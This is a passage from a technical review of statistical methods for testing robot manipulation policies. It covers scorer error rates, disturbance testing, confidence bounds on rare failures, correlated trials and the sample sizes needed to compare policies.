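### How scoring errors hide rare failures

Once resets are automatic, a lab can run enough trials to look for rare failures, and the scorer's accuracy becomes critical. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of rollouts. In 1,000 rollouts, which would take AutoEval a little over a day, 10 would fail and 990 would succeed. Suppose also that the scorer mislabels 4% of failures and 4% of successes, in line with the 96% accuracy Zhou and colleagues measured for their classifier after two months.

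The scorer detects 9.6 of the ten failures on average, but it also marks about 40 successes as failures. The recorded failure rate is therefore 4.9%, nearly five times the true rate, and four out of five recorded failures are successes. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because a scorer that marked every rollout as a success would be 99% accurate on this robot but detect no failures.

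If the tester knows how often the scorer makes each kind of mistake, a correction is possible. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *a* the share of successes that the scorer marks as failures, and *m* the share of failures that it marks as successes. The recorded failure rate *r* consists of the failures it catches and the successes it gets wrong:

*r* = *f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)*a*

Solving for the true rate gives

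*f* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

In the example, this gives (0.0492 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 0.01, the right answer. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if *a* and *m* add up to less than 1, meaning the scorer does better than guessing.

The correction removes the bias, but the false alarms still add noise to the estimate. Even if the tester knows both error rates exactly, estimating a 1% failure rate to the same precision takes many more trials with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect one. The figures in the table are for a scorer that is equally accurate on successes and failures.

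| Scorer accuracy | Recorded failures in 1,000 trials | Share that are false alarms | Trials needed, relative to a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108 | 92% | 15 times |
| 96% | 49 | 80% | 5.6 times |
| 99% | 20 | 50% | 2 times |

The 90% row corresponds to the classifiers that Bousmalis and colleagues trained. They used the classifiers to choose a robot's next task, but counted successes by eye for their published results. For another set of tasks, they had inherited a hand-written scoring rule and found that it rejected clear successes because the arm had not finished at the right height.

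In practice the tester does not know the error rates exactly, and for rare failures this uncertainty matters more than the noise. Suppose the tester checks 100 successful rollouts and finds four false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If the recorded failure rate is 4.9%, the corrected rate could be as high as 4%, or the formula could give a negative number. A negative number means only that the data are compatible with no failures.

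The other error rate, the share of real failures that the scorer misses, is even harder to measure because it requires a collection of real failures, which are rare. Researchers can stage failures by steering the arm, as Zhou and colleagues did for training, but an unusual failure may not look like the staged ones. If the scorer misses half of the real failures and raises no false alarms, a policy with a 1% failure rate appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and the error can't be detected from the recorded results.

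Watching the recordings is usually better than correcting the total. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person can review the reports of 50 trials in one or two minutes, removing trials that followed a bad reset and fixing wrong labels. At that rate, reviewing all 1,000 trials would take 20 to 40 minutes. Checking only the 49 recorded failures would take a minute or two and remove the false alarms, leaving 9.6 of the ten failures in the example. But this would not find failures that the scorer recorded as successes, so a random sample of the recorded successes needs checking too.

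### Resets after a disturbance

Disturbances push a scene outside the states a reset system has learned to handle. A policy working alone might drop a mug near its starting place, while a tester might tip one over, slide it behind another object or knock it off the table.

*Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that objects can be harder for a robot to grasp once they have tipped over. The paper's method helps a robot resume a task after a disturbance, partly by putting displaced objects back. In simulation, a motion planner made 50 attempts to grasp each household object in each position. It grasped one mug in every attempt when the mug stood upright, but in only 64% when it lay on its side. For a moka pot, the rate fell from 58% to 36%. Tipping made no difference for tins of soup, and a book lying the wrong way was too wide for the gripper to pick up.

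HALTER's planner can combine its skills in new orders, which should help with unfamiliar arrangements. But its designers assume that the skill library can reset the scene from any state in which a rollout ends. The kitchen library has skills for returning a pan from the stove or the table, but none for a pan that a tester has pushed into the sink. The scene graph can also be out of date. If a tester moves an object while an arm blocks the cameras, HALTER keeps the old position until the object comes back into view, and may plan the reset around that position.

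AutoEval's drawer is taped in place, which makes resets reliable but rules out moving it as a disturbance, an obvious one to test. Zhou and colleagues say their system doesn't support tests of robustness to changes such as new camera angles, lighting or distracting objects, because varying these in a controlled way could take major engineering work. They don't discuss people pushing the robot or moving things during a rollout, and nothing in their results suggests that this would be easier to support.

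The scores would also need new checks, because a classifier trained on tidy final scenes may mislabel an image that contains a tipped cup or a tester's sleeve. Error rates measured on ordinary rollouts would not be valid in the correction formula. AutoEval's handling of motor failures would be a more serious problem. If a tester's push makes the arm hit the table and the motors cut out, the system would rerun the trial and drop the original from the results, even though adversarial testing is meant to find this sort of failure. The software would have to record such trials as failures.

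Because the tester has to stay beside the robot anyway, an automatic reset could make testing slower. If HALTER does add 68 seconds to each episode, 20 disturbed trials would take about 23 minutes longer with automatic resets. The tester could do other work while waiting, but only for a minute or two at a time.

The set-up time is also hard to justify for a small test. Sixty manual resets at 53 seconds each take 53 minutes, less than the one to three hours needed to prepare an AutoEval scene. To save time, a lab would need to run hundreds of disturbed trials on the same task, which is hardly practical unless a machine also applies the disturbance.

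### Letting a machine apply the disturbance

In older tests, a person did this job entirely by hand. *Pay attention!* (2018) describes a judge who watched each rollout, decided whether the robot was likely to succeed, and only then disturbed it. The team stopped and discarded rollouts that were already clearly failing, so the results covered only failures that the disturbance could have caused. This avoids wasted trials, but it makes the failure rate depend on the judge, since a stricter judge would discard more doubtful attempts and make the policy look more robust. An automated system would need an explicit rule for the same decision.

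In *Spatial Attention*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) replaced the tester's hand with a motorised camera slider, which carried a red cube sideways at constant speed while a robot arm tried to lift it. They tested two versions of a policy, each with ten trials at each of five slider angles. The standard version, which plans a short series of movements and completes a fixed number of them before looking again, succeeded in 21 of 50 trials. The new version, which looks again sooner when the gripper is close to the cube, succeeded in 46.

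The slider gave both versions the same speeds and directions, which a person could not do reliably. It also made the disturbance predictable, because the cube was already moving as the gripper approached and did not swerve at the last moment. In simulated tests, Park and colleagues used a more adversarial rule that moved the object away at a right angle once the gripper came within a set distance. A slider with a distance sensor could probably do something similar in physical tests, but only along its track.

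Software can also disturb the robot through its own motors, with no extra equipment. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) describes such a test on a real robotic claw, with disturbances added to its joints as it turned an object. The paper also describes using a second robot arm as an opponent, but only in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues applied a random jolt to all six joints of a real arm, then replayed the identical jolt in the paired trial with their recovery method, so a tester could not push the favoured policy more gently. Their other physical disturbance still needed a person to move every object on the table halfway through the episode. With the recovery method, the policy's successes rose from 9 to 17 out of 20 episodes under one disturbance and from 4 to 19 out of 20 under the other.

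Their robot took a median of 47 seconds to pick up one object and put it elsewhere, including planning and perception. At that rate, returning all three objects after the operator had moved them would take well over two minutes, while a person could do it in a few seconds.

None of these studies reports running disturbed trials without anyone present, and Zhang and colleagues' results show why a lab might hesitate to do so. In their real-world tests of the unaided policy, 21 of 100 episodes ended in a collision or with the operator pressing the emergency stop. With the recovery method, five episodes ended this way, one of them because the jolt itself drove the arm into objects on the table. In three of the five conditions, the disturbance was only a change of instruction, so a robot can become dangerous without anyone touching it.

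The easiest test to automate would probably combine a small jolt with a scene like AutoEval's drawer. The drawer cannot roll away, the existing reset policy would still apply, and the final image would look much the same as after an ordinary rollout. If joint effort were limited and every motor failure counted, the robot might complete several hundred disturbed trials in a day. These trials would measure the failure rate for only one kind of jolt on one task, and a person would still have to test what happens when somebody grabs the drawer.

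## What twenty disturbed trials can establish

Published tests of this kind are small because a tester has to be present for every disturbed trial. HiFun, the tool-using robot hand, succeeded in 116 of 120 disturbed trials, split across six tasks with 20 trials each. Even a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate of one in seven.

### The disturbances in the HiFun test

The trials mixed several kinds of disturbance, such as new object positions and objects moved during the approach. Huang and colleagues don't specify who or what moved the objects, how far, or when. One of the three operators probably moved them by hand, but readers can't tell whether the operator followed a list or looked for disturbances that would make the robot fail.

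The paper also doesn't break down the 20 trials by type of disturbance. If the vial moved in ten of the pipette trials, only those ten provide evidence about moving vials.

Two of the four failures came when the robot was tightening a screw with a power drill, and the other two when it was using a pipette. The disturbances did not visibly lower the success rate on the pipette task, since the robot had also failed in 10% of its 50 ordinary trials.

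In separate tests, Huang and colleagues kept the arm still near the object and disturbed only the hand's part of the task. The hand pulled a tool from its tray in 19 of 20 trials with the toolbox turned by up to 30 degrees and the tool tilted by up to 20 degrees. It removed a drill bit in 18 of 20 trials with the drill turned by up to 30 degrees. When an external force disturbed the tool retrieval, the hand succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The paper doesn't report how strong the force was.

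These counts depend on what qualifies as a failure. HiFun's robot could realign itself and still succeed. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes that a 90% success rate with retries isn't equivalent to 90% on the first attempt. The definition of failure also has to cover safety violations. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding whether to accept a policy whose inner workings are hidden, counts a trial as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If only safety violations counted, a policy that stopped immediately would have a perfect record, and so would a robot that froze whenever a tester touched it.

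### Exact and Wilson intervals

A confidence interval gives the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with a result. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or more is 2.5%. If the trials are independent and have the same failure probability, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however few trials there are.

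The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation. With *p̂* as the observed failure rate and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When no trials fail, the standard error is zero, so the interval wrongly implies that the robot can never fail. Wilson's formula avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses Wilson's formula for physical tests with 30 trials per task. For a policy that assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, the interval for the success rate runs from 66.4% to 92.7%.

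The table applies both methods to HiFun's results. Its last column gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is lower than the top of the Clopper–Pearson interval because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

| Failures in 20 trials | HiFun tests with this result | Clopper–Pearson interval | Wilson interval | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four of the six tasks | 0–16.8% | 0–16.1% | 13.9% |
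| 1 | Tool retrieval at new angles, arm fixed | 0.1–24.9% | 0.9–23.6% | 21.6% |
| 2 | Drill and pipette tasks; bit removal and the force test, arm fixed | 1.2–31.7% | 2.8–30.1% | 28.3% |

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals look similar, but they can behave differently when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.8%. A single failure in 20 trials, which happens about 14% of the time, gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.9% and so misses the true rate. Including cases with two or more failures, the Wilson interval misses the true rate about 15% of the time, compared with about 1% for the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the better choice for safety claims, even though it is usually a little wider.

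The two failures on the drill task are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about one in 80 to almost one in three. They don't show that this task is harder than the four with no failures. A robot that failed 5% of the time on every task would have, on any one task, a 36% chance of no failures in 20 trials and a 26% chance of at least two.

Combining the six tasks gives four failures in 120 trials, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.9% to 8.3%. This interval is much narrower, but it describes the average failure rate over an equal mix of these six tasks, so one task could still have a high failure rate.

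When each of six tasks gets its own 95% bound, each bound can be wrong 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 26%. To keep that chance to 5% or less, a tester can divide the 5% error rate for each bound by six, which raises the upper bound for 20 clean trials from 13.9% to 21.3%.

### The bound when nothing fails

The upper bound for a test without failures is easy to derive. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

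(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. This approximation, known as the rule of three, slightly overstates the bound, most noticeably in small tests.

The table also shows how long the trials would take at RoboDojo's 67 seconds per trial and at the 2.4 minutes of labour per trial estimated for OpenVLA. Both figures come from undisturbed trials.

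| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Rule of three | Time at 67 seconds | Time at 2.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 11 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 22 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 56 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.9 hours | 4 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.6 hours | 12 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 56 hours | 120 hours |

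A test that bounds the failure rate below 1% fits into one or two working days. Bounding it below 0.1% takes seven eight-hour days at the faster testing rate and 15 at the slower one, for one task and one mix of disturbances.

The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate the user will tolerate. GS and colleagues keep this threshold separate from the confidence level, and accept a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at or below the threshold. With a 5% threshold and 95% confidence, a policy needs 59 trials without a failure, so none of HiFun's 20-trial tests could have passed.

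*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 physical trials for reporting a single rate, because this keeps the margin of error to at most about ten percentage points either way. The margin is widest when the robot succeeds about half the time. If the robot never fails in those 100 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%.

Small tests also often miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of trials has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 trials, and a 45% chance in 60. It takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The table gives the same number because both calculations find how many trials it takes for the chance of seeing no failures to fall to 5%.

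Even a good robot can have difficulty passing such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the target, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, a tenth of the target, it would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once. A plan that allows one failure is easier to pass but takes 473 trials. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand or use a sequential test, because adding trials after a failure changes the chance of error.

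### A tighter bound with a random number in it

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is often higher than it needs to be. With 20 trials there are only 21 possible failure counts, so the method can't achieve an error rate of exactly 5% for every true failure rate. If the true rate is 20%, for example, the one-sided upper bound is too low only when the robot never fails, which happens 1.2% of the time.

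*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a less common bound that removes this excess caution. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating a lower bound on the success rate. The sum can take any value in a continuous range, so the bound can have exactly 95% confidence. Among all lower bounds with that confidence, it falls short of the true success rate by the smallest average amount.

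One test used a robot arm trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With another red object on the table, the robot succeeded in four of 50 trials, and the lower bound on its success rate was 3.5%. With objects of other colours, it succeeded in 38 of 50, for a lower bound of 64.1%. A user who required a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy for use with objects of other colours.

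Clopper–Pearson gives a bound of 64.0% for 38 successes, so the gain over it was tiny in this case. Depending on the random number, the new bound could have been anywhere between 64.0% and 66.2%.

For a test without failures, the random number matters much more. If the number is *U*, the upper bound on the failure rate after 20 successes is

1 − (0.05 / (1 − *U*))^(1/20)

This gives 13.9% when *U* is 0, the same as Clopper–Pearson, and 10.9% when *U* is 0.5. When *U* is above 0.95, the formula no longer applies and the method sets the bound to zero, so one time in 20 a lab with 20 successes would report that its robot never fails. That is consistent with the method's 5% error rate, but it would be a reckless basis for a safety decision. Two labs with identical results would also publish different bounds, and a lab could redraw *U* until the bound was as low as it wanted. For small tests with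 few failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound seems preferable.

Vincent and colleagues also calculate how far the lower bound will fall below the true success rate on average, in the worst case, which is more useful for planning. For 50 trials at 95% confidence, this gap is 11.8 percentage points. A tester can choose an acceptable gap first and work out the number of trials from it.

Twenty trials can also bound the whole distribution of a graded score. The true share of trials scoring at or below any given level could be up to about 26 percentage points higher than the observed share. This margin is wider than the 14% for 20 successes because it applies to every possible score at once. A tester who cares about only one limit, such as recovering within ten seconds, should set it beforehand and count the trials that fail to meet it.

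### An hour without an intervention

Deployed robots repeat a task for hours without anyone preparing the scene each time, so some researchers measure how long a robot can run before it needs help. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a policy from Tommoro Robotics, uses a one-hour test in which a humanoid robot takes objects from two bins and drops them into a box passing on a conveyor belt. The test counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a cycle or the operator has to stop it.

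The mean time between interventions is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. The robot averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions. It completed 124 tasks with a success rate of 82.7%, which implies 26 interventions in 150 attempts. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the mean is about 94 to 210 seconds.

Suppose instead that the hour had passed without an intervention. With a mean time of *M* between interventions, the chance of none in a run of length *T* is e^(−*T*/*M*). Setting this to 5% gives

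*M* = *T* / 2.996

By the rule of three, applied to running time instead of trials, an hour without interventions supports a mean time between interventions of only about 20 minutes. A robot that needed help once an hour on average would still complete an hour without help 37% of the time. With one intervention in the hour, the supported mean falls to under 13 minutes. To support a mean of eight hours, a robot would have to run for 24 hours without help.

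AutoEval's 24-hour run had three interventions, or one every eight hours on average. The 95% lower bound on the mean time between interventions is only about 3.1 hours.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for the conveyor task. The bins start with more than 100 objects in random piles, and a bad arrangement can cause several failures in a row. The operators shuffled the bins by hand after five consecutive interventions, and refilled them if they were less than 10% full and the robot failed three times in a row. These rules keep the difficulty fairly steady but stop long runs of failures that might continue in a warehouse without such help.

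Robot speed also affects mean time between interventions. In simulation, a faster version of the policy more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and raised the success rate from 76.8% to 78.5%. But its mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because it made more attempts per hour and so had more chances to fail.

Nobody disturbed the robot during these runs. In a continuous test with disturbances, the result would depend on how often the tester interfered. If the tester moved an object every five minutes, an hour without failures would include 12 disturbances and put an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate per disturbance. It makes sense to report both the running time and the number of disturbances.

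### Trials that share a session

All these bounds assume that trials are independent. Trials in the same session share a tester, lighting, camera position and motor temperature, so if one of these is unfavourable, several trials may fail together. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*, between the outcomes of two trials in the same session. If every session has *m* trials, the correlation increases the variance of the observed failure rate by a factor called the design effect:

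*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. Suppose a tester runs 60 trials in six sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 60 trials are about as informative as 32 independent trials. If all of them succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 4.9% to about 9%.

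A correlation of 0.1 is plausible. With an overall failure rate of 20%, it means the underlying failure rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy, its success rate changed by much more, from 13 in 20 trials to 0 in 8.

Spreading the trials over twelve sessions of five would make them count as about 43 independent trials, although each extra session adds set-up time. Adding trials to the same six sessions helps less and less, and with a correlation of 0.1 all the trials together can never count as more than 60 independent ones. If all 20 trials on a HiFun task came from one session with this correlation, they would count as about seven, and 20 successes would put an upper bound of roughly 35% on the failure rate.

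If no trial fails, the tester can't tell how large the correlation is, because there are no failures to compare between sessions. The tester has to estimate it from other trials or treat each session as a single observation. With the second approach, six sessions without a failure bound the chance that a session contains any failure at 39%, which is safe but not very informative.

Continuous runs have the same problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks without resets, warns that each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left. Analysts should therefore treat the whole run as the unit or account for the dependence between jobs, although the usual corrections can be unreliable with few runs. The 150 attempts in the conveyor test came from a single run, so they can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

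Several trials can also use the same object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that claims about unseen objects depend on how many objects were tested, however many trials each one received. Yamada and colleagues ran 30 moving-object trials with five objects. If those five were a random sample, even a perfect score would only have put an upper bound of 45% on the share of similar objects that the robot can't handle.

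Trials can also share a tester. Song and colleagues had the same person run all their trials, which removes differences between testers but ties the results to that person's habits. If this tester always reaches in from the left, more trials with them won't show how the robot copes with a reach from the right.

### When the failure rate changes during the test

Warming motors can raise the failure rate from one trial to the next. If the trials are otherwise independent, a clean run, meaning one without failures, still gives an upper bound on the average failure rate over those trials. For a given average, a clean run is most likely when every trial has the same failure probability, so a bound that assumes equal probabilities is conservative when they differ. But the average may not apply later in the day. AutoEval's robot arm began to perform worse after about eight hours, which a clean first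 hour would not have revealed.

A tester who improves during the trials causes a similar problem. If the first ten slides are clumsy and the last ten are well aimed, 20 recoveries bound the robot's average failure rate across both kinds. The failure rate against well-aimed slides could be much higher, and only ten trials measured it.

Using the results to decide when to stop is more damaging. Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials until enough of them have gone well. Suppose a robot's true failure rate is 15%. It has about a 4% chance of succeeding in all 20 trials of a test, which would make the 14% upper bound wrong. If the lab runs five such tests and reports only one with no failures, the chance of publishing the wrong bound rises to 18%. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of trials and the method for choosing starting conditions before the test begins.

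The bound also applies only to the policy the lab tested. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the earlier successes no longer count towards a new bound, because the new version may fail in situations that the old one handled. Each new version would need another 2,995 trials without a failure to bound its failure rate below 0.1%.

Changes outside the policy also affect its success rate. Gao and colleagues report that in one simulated benchmark, changes to the camera view reduced a policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. *ArmnetBench v0.1* ran each task in only one robot cell and didn't test whether supposedly identical cells give the same success rates. A bound from one cell may therefore not apply to another running the same software.

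### What earlier evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis can combine the 20 trials with earlier evidence. The tester first describes the plausible failure rates with a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. The prior is often a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). After *k* failures in *n* trials, it becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), so the prior works like a record of *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes.

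The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates as equally likely. After 20 successes, it gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 13.3%, close to the exact confidence bound of 13.9%. Unlike a confidence bound, this is a direct statement about this particular robot, but it depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also standard and gives a limit of 9.0%. Neither prior contains any information about robots, but in a test this small the choice between them changes the limit by more than four percentage points.

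Evidence from ordinary trials can make a larger difference. On each of the four tasks where HiFun had no failures under disturbance, it also succeeded in all 50 ordinary trials. If the tester starts with a uniform prior and counts those 50 trials the same as disturbed ones, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 13.3% to 4.1%. If each counts as a fifth of a disturbed trial, the limit falls to 9.2%. The ordinary trials can't show which weight is right, because they don't test how the robot reacts when the object moves.

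A robot that fails in 10% of undisturbed trials is unlikely to fail in only 1% of trials when someone is trying to disrupt it. Undisturbed trials can therefore suggest a minimum for the disturbed failure rate, but they are weak evidence for a maximum.

Earlier disturbed trials are more relevant, especially if they used the same robot and similar disturbances. The tester could also assume that the six HiFun tasks have related failure rates, which would make 14% look rather high for a task with no failures. But the tasks differ in how much alignment they need, which may be why all the failures were in the drill and pipette tasks.

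For very rare failures, the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the prior. A tester who started with a uniform prior and then saw 20 successes would also need earlier evidence equivalent to about 2,970 disturbed trials without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability. The 20 new trials would then make up less than 1% of the evidence.

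## How many trials a comparison needs

A test of 20 trials gives only a loose limit on one policy's failure rate. Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both measured rates are uncertain and the difference between them may be small. In one of the most careful comparisons on physical robots, Toyota Research Institute ran 50 rollouts per policy on each task and still could not tell its two main policies apart in seven of 13 tests.

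### The Toyota evaluation

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot learns a task better after training on many others. They trained a policy, which they call a large behavior model, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on recordings of one task. They compared it mainly with a policy of the same design trained only on that task's recordings. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2026, and the team has released the data behind its figures.

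The two-armed robots attempted eight physical tasks, from moving a kiwi to the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy ran 50 times per task and condition, for 1,800 physical rollouts in all. These would take more than 33 hours if each lasted 67 seconds, as in RoboDojo, and slicing an apple probably takes longer than that. In simulation, each policy usually ran 200 times per task and condition, for more than 47,000 rollouts in all.

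For the physical tests, the evaluator matched the scene to a reference image and ran every policy from that scene in random order before moving to the next. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. Other people later rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those they rescored.

The table compares the success rates of the fine-tuned and single-task policies. "Changed conditions" means new lighting, textures and camera positions in simulation, and a different robot station or unfamiliar objects in the physical tests.

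| Tests | Number | Fine-tuned policy better | Single-task policy better | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, familiar tasks | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Physical, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical, new long tasks | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Simulated, familiar tasks | 16 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Simulated, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 16 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

A test that finds no clear difference between policies does not show that they are equally good. When Barreiros and colleagues pooled the tasks in each set, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better in every set. Pooling three physical tasks gives 150 rollouts per policy instead of 50, but the result describes the average over those tasks, not any one of them.

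In simulation, the fine-tuned policy's clear wins rose from three to ten when conditions changed, and its pooled lead widened. This suggests that broad training makes a policy more robust. The physical results support this less clearly, with two wins in three ordinary tests and two in five changed ones.

Testing directly whether a change in conditions widens the gap between two policies takes more data, because it involves four success rates instead of two. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap takes about twice as many trials per policy and condition as detecting a ten-point gap. Human disturbances require the same four-rate comparison. If policy B beats policy A when a tester slides the cup, B may just be better at picking up cups. To show that the disturbance lowers B's success rate less, the tester also has to run both policies without it.

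Toyota's team aimed for success rates around 50% and avoided changes that would make most rollouts fail, because two policies that both fail every time cannot be compared. Nobody disturbed the robots during these rollouts, but the same approach would suit an adversarial test. A tester could use a few pilot trials to find a slide that makes the robot fail in some trials but not all.

The study also tested only particular trained policies. Because training involves randomness, a second run of the same method on the same data could produce a better or worse policy. This matters more to a researcher choosing a training method than to a buyer choosing between two finished policies.

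### Calculating the sample size

Suppose two policies have true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each runs *n* independent trials. If both instead had the average rate, *p̄*, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*). In a standard two-sided test, the observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times this standard error.

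When the true rates differ, the standard error of the gap is √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*). For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold. Setting the true gap equal to the threshold plus this margin and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For success rates of 60% and 70%, the average is 65%. The numerator is then (1.322 + 0.563)², or about 3.56, and dividing by 0.1² gives 356 trials per policy. The table shows other cases and the time needed to test both policies, at 67 seconds per trial.

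| True success rates | Trials per policy | Time for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 1.2 hours |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 3.1 hours |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 13 hours |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 55 hours |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Confirming a small improvement in an already reliable policy also takes many trials. Showing that a new version has cut the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes 435 trials per version.

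The same formula gives the smallest difference that a fixed number of trials can reliably detect. If one policy succeeds half the time, 20 trials per policy give 80% power only when the other succeeds about 90% of the time, a gap of 40 points. With 50 trials per policy, the gap has to be about 27 points. The formula slightly underestimates the number of trials needed in small tests. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the normal approximation, needs about 25 trials per policy rather than 20 to distinguish 50% from 90%.

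Comparing two confidence intervals by eye is a poor substitute for this kind of test. If one policy succeeds in 25 of 50 trials and the other in 36 of 50, their 95% Wilson intervals overlap (37% to 63% and 58% to 83%). But a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. Barreiros and colleagues warn against concluding from overlap that two policies are no different.

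### Why published differences may be noise

Barreiros and colleagues conclude that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They argue that differences between current methods are small compared with the random variation in robot tests, and that many of the effects they found could be measured only with unusually large samples and careful statistics.

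Most robot tests use far fewer trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action policies and similar systems and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None reported confidence intervals or statistical tests comparing matched trials.

Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 60% and another 70%, and each gets 20 trials. The worse policy will score higher about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten. A researcher who goes by the higher score will therefore fail to identify the better policy about three times in ten.

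A significance test prevents some of these mistakes but introduces others when the sample is small. With 20 trials per policy, the test would detect this ten-point difference only about 10% of the time. The observed gap would have to be about 30 points to be significant, so any published estimate would be at least three times too large.

Some methods that pass the test would not be real improvements. Suppose half of all new methods raise the success rate from 60% to 70% and the other half change nothing. With 20 trials per policy, about 10% of the real improvements and 2.5% of the ineffective methods would pass, so about one in five reported improvements would be false. With 356 trials per policy, that share would fall to about 3%.

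The Toyota simulations suggest that small differences between policies are common. With 200 rollouts per policy, a standard test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 14 percentage points when one policy succeeds half the time, yet 12 of the 16 ordinary comparisons were inconclusive. Very large effects need fewer trials. The 50-point gap in the motorised-slider test, for example, is far too large to be due to chance.

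### The pancake example and its missing trial count

In 2024, Kress-Gazit and other researchers at Toyota and Cornell argued for better statistics. In one of their examples, robots had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 rollouts (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%).

With a uniform prior, there was still an 11% probability that B was the better policy. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability would be negligible. If 83% and 65% were the true rates, a new test would need about 86 trials per policy for 80% power, nearly five times as many as in the original test.

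Their advice covers how to run and report a test. In October 2026, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticised it for setting no minimum number of trials and no required interval width. A team could follow every recommendation and still run too few trials to learn which policy is better.

The criticism is fair, although no single minimum would suit every comparison. The survey also notes that Toyota chose its 50 physical and 200 simulated rollouts without calculating how many it needed. Fifty trials per policy would detect a difference between rates of 60% and 80% only about 59% of the time. It would be more useful to require a team to state the smallest difference that matters and calculate the number of trials from it.

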